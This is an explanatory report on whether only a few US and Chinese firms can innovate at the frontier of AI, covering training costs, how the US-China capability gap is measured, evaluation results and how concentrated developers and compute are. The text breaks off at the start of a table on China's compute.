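# Great-power competition and frontier AI: the claim that only a few US and Chinese firms can innovate at the frontier

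## How frontier AI is built and where the claim comes from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A single general-purpose model can write, program, translate and interpret images, whereas earlier AI systems did one job each. Much of the debate on AI policy starts from the claim that only a handful of firms, all of them American or Chinese, can innovate at the frontier, and that everyone else has to buy from them or copy them. Many authors then describe the United States and China as being in a race, often comparing it to the Cold War.

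People disagree about how close to the best a model must be to count as a frontier model. To explain how developers build frontier models, it is enough to use the term loosely to mean the flagship models of the best-known US and Chinese firms.

### From raw data to a running model

A large AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of small calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. Developers use an algorithm to set the weights rather than writing them by hand. They feed the network examples, measure how far off its output is, and let the algorithm adjust the weights to shrink the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, sets out the stages of development.

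Building a frontier model starts with data. Staff and contractors gather text, code, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard form. This can take a lot of labour.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples and its weights come to encode grammar, facts and common patterns of argument. With text, the task is mostly to predict the next fragment. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which the developer owns or rents. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

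Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as good answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. The score may come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Developers also use post-training to produce "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as moderate in its use of compute (processing power and the chips that supply it) and heavy in its use of labour. It also reports that since January 2025, progress has come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the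 time of use, and less from model size.

The popular picture leaves out the most expensive part of the work, which is finding out what to do. Before a laboratory commits its chips to a long run, it tries out many recipes at smaller scale. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave the reason in an interview that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes: the large spend pays off only if the algorithm is right beforehand. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put numbers on this for the research institute Epoch AI. They took what three companies spent on research compute and compared it with an estimate of what the final runs of their released models had cost. The estimate is simple in form:

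cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. For example, if a run needs 10²⁵ operations and its chips peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it takes about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $22 million.

On this method, final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese firm Z.ai and 22.6% at another Chinese firm, MiniMax. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax spent $216 million and $141 million over roughly comparable twelve-month periods. Three firms are a small sample, and the error bars are wide (MiniMax's figure drops to about 12% without its video models). Still, all three spent most of the money on something other than the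 model they ended up selling. This matters for the claim because much of what experiments produce is knowledge of what works, which competitors can acquire without paying for the experiments.

Finally, the developer runs the model for users, which is called inference. Answering a question usually occupies chips for a moment, but a reasoning model, or an "agent" that carries out a long task with software tools, occupies them for much longer. Inference costs money but also brings in revenue that helps pay for the next model. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on inference, and had revenue of $4.5 billion.

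### What it takes

Frontier AI requires chips, power, data, researchers and money, but not all of them limit development at the same stage. Chips matter most in pre-training, experiments and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold AI chips with the combined processing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s. The chips need buildings, electricity, cooling water and skilled workers to install them. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, points out that Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, depends on critical minerals whose supply China dominates.

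Raw data seems less of a barrier, since much of it comes from the public internet, but the specialised examples for post-training require money and experts' time. Tugendhat and Ahlberg stress in *The Two Empires of AI* that few researchers can train and operate a model at the largest scale, and that they move readily between countries.

Most of the other inputs can be bought, and spending on them has grown quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is close to what OpenAI spent on its final training runs in 2024, around $500 million, but well below the cost of all the research behind them. By late 2026, the estimate looks low for a firm trying to stay ahead. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all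 of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### Who the developers are, and how they release their models

According to Epoch AI, the five laboratories with the most compute at the end of 2025 were all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have been narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, with Anthropic well behind. But the laboratory with more compute does not necessarily have the better model. In spring 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security holes in software. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats that release as a turning point in the competition between the US and China.

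The Chinese list is less settled. For a study of how Chinese laboratories work, based on more than 1,600 job advertisements, Epoch AI chose six of the most notable: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and Alibaba (the e-commerce and cloud group). Other firms keep appearing. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery platform, claimed to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors, though the job advertisements suggest that laboratories still rely on Nvidia while they explore domestic chips. Firms also drop off the list. Around the time of DeepSeek's rise, the Chinese start-ups to watch were the "six little dragons", which Osawa, in *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles*, lists as MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Only the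 first three are among Epoch AI's six.

The two groups also tend to release their models differently. With a closed release, the weights stay on the developer's machines and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model. Most leading American models are closed, while many leading Chinese ones are open-weight, although American firms publish open models too. The developer cannot recall weights once they are published, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than with a closed model. But a firm or university with little money can build on an open-weight model instead of doing its own pre-training.

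According to a June commentary in Fortune (2026), less capital, less access to advanced chips and smaller profits at home push Chinese firms to release their models openly, keep costs low and seek foreign markets. This approach has won them users. In mid-July, by Fortune's count, the top five models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many models, were all Chinese. OpenRouter does not capture customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, however. Chinese firms are also far behind in revenue. On Epoch AI's figures, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

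### How the claim took shape

American worry about a Chinese lead in AI dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that US technology and defence circles took notice at once.

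A year later, *AI Superpowers* (2018) made the two-country picture popular. In it, Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who had held senior posts in American technology companies, argued that China would excel in AI because it had more data, more engineers, more aggressive start-ups and a government that backed them. He thought that deep learning, the method behind today's models, had come to reward brute force more than invention, and that this suited China. His argument already contrasted American inventors with Chinese implementers, but he considered implementation the greater advantage. Current versions of the claim rely mostly on chips and capital, which were not central to Lee's case. Critics writing in *Foreign Affairs* that autumn objected that Lee overrated Chinese data and state investment, and treated AI as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

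After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many in Washington were reassured by a different view, that China could imitate but not innovate. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, cast doubt on that view. According to JPMorganChase, R1's performance and training efficiency revealed a far narrower gap than many had expected, and the bank's analysts now call the old assumption a fallacy. R1 alone does not support so strong a conclusion, since it can show that DeepSeek was close behind and resourceful, but not whether it could take the lead. The same analysts place DeepSeek's later V4 behind the frontier.

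The fullest statement of the claim is *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), published in *Foreign Affairs* on 10 February 2026. It asserts that the United States and China will control the future of AI, citing their combined share of top researchers, computing power and investment. The article argues that in earlier technological revolutions, countries behind the frontier could adopt new capabilities gradually and catch up. It expects a feedback loop to prevent this with AI, as more compute yields better models, which attract users, whose revenue pays for more compute. "Middle powers" such as France, India and the United Kingdom would then depend on decisions made in Washington and Beijing. The article concedes that much depends on whether small gaps in performance turn out to be decisive, and on whether "fast following", efficient imitation at a distance of a year or so, remains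 possible.

Similar accounts have appeared since. In October Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, described two "AI empires" in *Foreign Affairs*, with frontier AI in the hands of a few American and Chinese companies. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese digest of the essay, endorsed the analysis but objected to calling China an "empire", which it saw as Western bias. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, takes the perspective of other countries and complains that they have little say in how the two powers build, test and govern the technology.

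### A description, a premise, and four separate claims

Some people use these claims only to describe the industry, but others use them to argue for what governments should do, which is now routine in Washington. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race"; Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compares the thinking behind it to the space race, with one finish line and one victor. The same premise has been used to justify keeping advanced chips from China and selling them to other countries. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that in May 2025 David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, cited the need to win the race as a reason to sell such chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Companies have used the premise against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restrictions on facial recognition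 would let Chinese competitors pull ahead.

A premise needs more support than a description. It is enough for a description to be roughly right today, whereas a policy built on the claim needs it to stay right for as long as the policy runs. And the claim is really four claims, any of which could fail while the others stand:

1. There is a frontier, a leading edge that one can locate, and it makes a real difference whether a firm is on it or somewhat behind.
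2. Few firms are on it.
3. Those firms are American and Chinese.
4. Everyone else can copy the leaders but cannot innovate.

Sources disagree about who counts as "everyone else". Winter-Levy and Leicht treat the middle powers as the imitators and place China among the leaders. But the consultancy BCG (2026) calls China itself a "fast follower", and the assumption that R1 called into question was about Chinese firms. If China is a follower, the frontier is American, and grouping China with the US needs another justification. If Chinese firms do innovate at the frontier, they have done so with less capital and fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, which makes it harder to be sure that nobody else could.

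## What "the frontier" means and how the gap is measured

On a strict definition, the frontier is the best model at a given date, or the few best if their scores are too close to separate. A looser definition includes every model within some number of months of the best one, so the number of firms at the frontier depends on the cutoff chosen. Some sources also use the word for a smaller field. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote of a "domestic frontier" in China and a "global open-weight model frontier" in its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it placed behind the leading American models.

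"The gap" is just as loose a term. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates two meanings. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was as capable as the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the level the leader has now. If F(t) is the leader's best score at date t, and C(t) the follower's, then:

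backward-looking gap = t − (the last date on which F was no higher than C(t))

forward-looking gap = (the first date on which C will be at least F(t)) − t

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but they differ when progress is uneven. Suppose the follower's best model matches what the leader had five months ago. If the leader then releases a far better model, the backward-looking gap is still five months right after the release, although the follower now has to improve much more to catch up. People usually quote the backward-looking gap because it can be measured, while the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

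Both gaps also depend on whether unreleased models are counted. Outsiders can test only models they can access, so nearly all published figures compare released ones. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. He warns that it may not have been the same version as the one announced. Counting internal models would therefore add weeks or months to the American lead, unless Chinese firms also use their models internally for some time before releasing them.

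### Months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam marking, to estimate each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The estimates are the values that best fit all the observed results. The scores therefore account for benchmark difficulty, and the method can also score models that haven't been tested on every benchmark. The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

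On this index, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap reached 14 months in spring 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

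Epoch AI's scores, published with data from 1 September 2026, give an updated figure under the same rule. Every record-setting model was still American. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July with a score of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro had raised the American frontier from 156.2 to 158.6 on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind at release. One day earlier, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was still the best Chinese model, the gap had been 7.1 months. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3, and the gap had grown to 5.9 months.

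A backward-looking gap normally widens by a day every day, then drops sharply when the follower releases something better. Measuring it just after a big Chinese release makes China look closer than it usually is, and measuring it just before one makes China look further away. An average over many months is more informative than a single reading.

The example also shows how much a loose definition depends on its cut-off. On 1 September, a three-month window would have excluded every Chinese model, while a six-month window would have included Kimi K3 by a few days. Even that is more precise than the data allow, since the 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3 (154.7 to 159.7) overlaps widely with the one for GPT-5.4 Pro. A gap between two countries compares only the best firm in each, so it doesn't reflect that Kimi K3 scored at least as high as any model from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI on that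 date.

### How the gap can look closed

Other measures give a very different impression. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, an annual survey of the field, puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites the Stanford institute that produces the index among those who think China is erasing the US lead this year.

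The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where users see two answers to their question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39. On the standard Elo formula, the share of votes that the American model should win against the Chinese one is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

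So users would slightly prefer the American model, choosing its answer about 56 times in 100. The percentage gap, which is 39 divided by 1,464, is arbitrary. An Elo scale has no natural zero, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, but the American model would still win about 56% of votes.

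Even the 56% reflects only what users prefer on the questions they happen to ask. Many good models can answer an ordinary question well, so votes on those questions probably depend on tone and layout as much as on ability. Failing at long programming tasks does little to lower a model's Arena score if few voters assign them.

LiveBench, a set of test questions, produced a similar headline in October. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. A score of zero is meaningful on LiveBench, but scores cannot exceed 100. As the leading models approach that limit, their scores bunch together whether or not their abilities converge. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, about 14% more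 than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's.

The measured gap also depends on which benchmarks an index includes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world on its Intelligence Index in July, but the model had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American firms released newer ones. In a July post, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, where its score was preliminary. scaling01 argues that the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability, because it gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming problems. That seems fair, although everyday usefulness is what most customers pay for.

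By late November, however, the same index showed a large American lead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, or 28% less. Part of the change came from new American models. But Artificial Analysis had also changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did somewhat worse, so the November figures are not directly comparable with July's.

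In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asks why Americans keep hearing that China is catching up when evaluations consistently put it months behind. Qian blames anxiety about losing a race, which leads people to believe selective evidence. Anxiety probably explains some of the confusion, but some also arises because a lag of several months and a difference of 3% can both be correct measurements of the gap between the same two models. When the frontier moves quickly, a few months of progress may add only a few points on a test that most good models nearly pass.

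### Eight points and four months

The choice of method also matters within a single index. Epoch AI reports that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight ECI points, or four months. These two numbers do not seem to fit together. According to Epoch AI's own trend, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that speed eight points take:

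8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Epoch AI also likens the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculates them on many random resamples of its benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up with a former leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous test. When Epoch AI instead requires the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

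The last month or so of the difference probably arises because the frontier rises in steps, one for each record-setting model. Epoch AI counts back to the end of a step, the day before a better model appeared. A straight trend line reaches the same score earlier, which makes the lag longer. The trend also covers almost two years, while the lag covers five months.

Four months is therefore roughly the shortest lag that the data do not rule out, and six or seven months is the better central estimate. The rule for near-ties also helps explain why Epoch AI puts open models four months behind and Chinese models seven, even though the leading Chinese and open-weight models are largely the same. The two studies treat near-ties differently and cover different periods, so their averages are not directly comparable.

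Epoch AI gives two reasons why even its own method may understate the lag. Leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

### What government testers found

A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark without cheating. The questions are on the internet and may end up in the training data, and a team that knows which tests people will look at can train the model on similar tasks. Evaluators try to avoid this with held-out tests, whose questions they do not publish.

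CAISI (2026) used two such tests in April 2026, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. One was a semi-private set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the other was PortBench, its own test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The full evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI chose them before it saw any results. Like Epoch AI, it used a form of item response theory, in which the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's capability and the task's difficulty:

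chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

The estimated gap between DeepSeek V4 and the leading American models depended on who chose the benchmarks. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, compared the results with those of earlier American models, and concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

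| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

In software engineering, DeepSeek V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 behind on the held-out one, PortBench. The wider gap could mean that DeepSeek V4 was tuned to the public test, or that PortBench is harder and better at telling the strongest models from the rest. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost exactly the same pattern, dropping from 73% to 41%, which suggests the second explanation. The CAISI results fit both, and either way they show a larger gap on difficult tasks.

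Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leans towards seeing the gap as a difference in kind. He writes in *Import AI 465* (2026) that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones, and that people in the industry call this missing quality "big model smell". Anthropic sells proprietary models, and the scores of GPT-5.4 mini suggest that being proprietary does not explain the difference.

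CAISI's overall scores put the gap in April at 460 points, with GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800. The scale is like Arena's, except that the points describe the odds of solving a task instead of winning a vote. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore more than twelve times as high as DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. On Arena, by contrast, the best American and Chinese models were 39 points apart.

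CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also restricts China's access to AI chips, and the headline of its report on earlier DeepSeek models included the words "Shortcomings and Risks", so there is reason to be cautious about its evaluation. But CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, which limits how far it could steer the result, and Epoch AI's separate calculation gives a similar result. On the ECI, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 points, just under GPT-5's 150.

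### Cyber capability

Two government evaluations from July 2026 cover only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only the older Opus 4.5. The institute has less confidence in the network tests because there are fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

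This is evidence that the gap was narrowing, but in Epoch AI's broader index the open-weight lag grew slightly, from three months on average before October 2025 to four in early 2026. Both findings can be true because hacking is only one skill, and the British institute warns against drawing conclusions about others.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot AI released the model. One test asked models to exploit 41 real security holes in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the most capable models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 holes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got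 to 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. The results therefore compare what the models can do, but ordinary customers do not get the American models without safeguards. The assessment does not express the gap in months, and Kimi K3's overall score is based on a single benchmark. Still, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that CAISI's chart shows Chinese models below the American trend throughout, with both rising since early 2025.

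### How long catching up might take

Hacking also shows that a backward-looking measure of the gap can miss a jump by the leaders. UK AISI describes the April advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from before that jump. The institute points out that GLM-5.2's four-month lag doesn't show how long open models will need to make the same jump.

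scaling01 tried to estimate this for general ability. Extending the trend of Chinese ECI scores, the post expects a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview by March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. If Moonshot AI and Z.ai keep up their own faster pace, they would get there in late December 2026, after a little under nine months. Both estimates are about twice the backward-looking gap of around five months that the post gives for Kimi K3.

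These forecasts are fragile. Anthropic published a Mythos Preview score only on its own version of the index, so scaling01 had to convert it. scaling01's post also gave Kimi K3 a preliminary 155.5 points, and Epoch AI's later figure of 157.3 would make the catch-up date earlier. The trends may also not stay linear. Tom's Hardware expects tighter control of rented chips and of distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) to push the Chinese lag up to nine months. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the long-run average.

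Whether a lead of this size matters depends on how it will be used. UK AISI treats the months-long gap as the time that defenders, such as software companies and network operators, have to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them. The value of a lead for national strategy is much less clear. On a visit to Washington, Qian repeatedly heard that the United States should get further ahead so that it would have room to slow down. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody she spoke to seemed to have a clear answer.

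## How few firms there are, and whose they are

The number of firms at the frontier rises quickly once the definition allows for a lag. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores for models released up to 2 August 2026 to sort developers by their backward-looking gap (how long ago the record score was at their level). Scores within one point again count as equal.

| Distance from the frontier | American developers | Chinese developers | Total |
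|---|---|---|---|
| Within one point of the record | Anthropic, OpenAI | none | 2 |
| Within six months | also Google DeepMind, Meta | Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek | 7 |
| Within twelve months | also SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines | also Z.ai, MiniMax | 11 |

On the strictest count, the frontier is entirely American and even more concentrated than the claim suggests. Since GPT-4 took the record in March 2023, 18 models have held it. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. Meta and SpaceXAI have never held it, although both are among the five laboratories with the most compute.

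Three of the seven firms counted with a six-month lag are Chinese, as are five of the eleven counted with a twelve-month lag. None of the counts includes a firm from a third country. The closest, the French firm Mistral AI, was about 16 months behind in these data.

The six-month count could easily have been different. Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek qualified only because of the one-point allowance. OpenAI had raised the record on 5 February, so all three would have dropped out within days unless they released something better. SpaceXAI fell short by less than 0.2 points. The confidence intervals are several points wide, so the evidence supports little more than a range of four to eight firms.

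The table probably also leaves out some Chinese firms. ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi all build large models, but none of them has a score in it. New firms can still join. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, entered the data in July 2026, about eight months behind the leaders. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that both countries have a number of organisations near the edge of AI capabilities. That is true if the frontier includes firms some months behind the leaders, but not if it includes only firms at the record score.

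### Competitive among firms, concentrated among countries

A list of names gives every firm the same weight. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which takes account of size. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the firms' percentage shares of a market, then:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

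Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each stage of AI production, with data up to July 2026. The index for developers was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to some 20 firms of equal size. The index for models grouped by country instead rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026.

The country figure for 2025 follows from the shares of the two largest countries. Of the 164 models in the sample, Chinese organisations released 79, or 48%, and American ones 68, or 41%:

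48² + 41² = 2,304 + 1,681 = 3,985

The other 11% of models would add at most 121 points, if they all came from one country. The index was therefore about 4,000, equivalent to two and a half countries with equal shares of the models.

The index for countries is so much higher because grouping firms by country adds their shares together before squaring them. Suppose ten American and ten Chinese firms each had 5% of a market. The index for firms would be 20 × 5² = 500, while the index for countries would be 50² + 50² = 5,000. A customer unhappy with one supplier could choose from 19 others, but the two governments together could restrict the whole market. The country index is therefore the right one for questions about state power, such as what would happen if a government banned exports. It is a poor guide to how hard firms compete, because rivals in the same country act independently.

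The 2026 figure of 5,539 deserves less weight. Akimitsu calls it provisional because it rests on only 23 models. It also indicates one country leading rather than two equal powers, since an even split between two countries gives exactly 5,000 and any higher score means that one country has more than half. If each model belongs to a single country, 23 models can produce this score only if one country has 16, another has six, and a third has one. If two of the leading country's models had come from the runner-up instead, the index would have been 4,934.

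A more basic problem is that all of these figures count releases regardless of capability, so a firm that publishes many models looks bigger than one that publishes a few excellent ones. A sample with 164 frontier models in one year also uses a very loose definition of the frontier.

Akimitsu's measure of usage avoids the first problem. On the marketplace OpenRouter, the concentration index across providers was 1,149 on 20 July 2026, the level expected if about nine firms had equal shares. The largest provider had 19% of use. Chinese models accounted for about 66% and American ones for 33%. Because OpenRouter misses direct sales, the Chinese share of all use is probably much lower. Still, both usage and releases suggest that many firms compete in a market dominated by two countries.

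### Three American leaders and a crowd of Chinese firms

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes three American companies competing at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of Chinese firms producing competitive models. Besides the well-known Chinese laboratories, he includes Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime.

Chinese developers' origins vary more than those of American developers, which are mostly venture-backed companies or technology giants. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai spun off from Tsinghua University. Xiaomi, which makes phones and many other products, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter. ByteDance's strength is video generation, where its Seedance model is among the most capable.

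Gul concludes from this that China could stay in the competition even if one or two of its firms stumbled, and that outsiders find it harder to predict where the next strong model will come from. Gul also suggests that no single Chinese firm may ever overtake the American leaders in everything, but that different firms may outdo them at different things.

Part of the contrast comes from using two thresholds. Gul counts American firms that compete for the record but Chinese firms that have competitive models. The numbers are much closer with a single threshold. Epoch AI's scores put six American firms and five Chinese ones within twelve months of the frontier, and Akimitsu's looser sample has 68 American models and 79 Chinese ones. Maintaining a family of models also doesn't prove that a firm is near the frontier. Gul's list includes Baichuan, whose latest model in Epoch AI's data dates from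 September 2023.

But his main point holds, even if "dozens" is too generous. No Chinese firm stands out from the rest as OpenAI and Anthropic do from other American developers. Three Chinese firms were within six months of the frontier, and they are very different businesses. Alibaba is a conglomerate, Moonshot AI is a start-up, and DeepSeek is the offshoot of a fund. Treating "China" as one competitor with one strategy is therefore misleading, and weakening a single firm would probably do little to slow China down.

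### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Compute is more concentrated than model development, but published shares vary because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, equivalent to five million Nvidia H100 chips.

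Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar number, 72%, for the share of compute that has ended up in the United States since 2022. About 10% went to China, including chips that China made itself. The similarity is a coincidence, because the 71% figure is based on who owns the chips and the 72% figure on which country they are in. An American hyperscaler's data centre in Europe counts only towards the 71%, and SpaceXAI's chips in Tennessee count only towards the 72%.

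OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from the hyperscalers and other cloud companies, so neither figure shows who uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five laboratories with the most compute probably had less than half of the total between them. The rest went to other developers, firms running open-weight models, and tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

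Owning chips doesn't put a company at the frontier. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own vast numbers of them, but in Epoch AI's data none of the three had a model of its own within a year of the record. They have power because they decide which developers can rent their chips. That may change, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

Estimates of China's share of the world's compute range from 5% to 14%, depending on what they include. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the sources one by one in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would have the same processing power). The last column below compares the running total with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

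| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Running total as a share of the world's |
|---|---|---|
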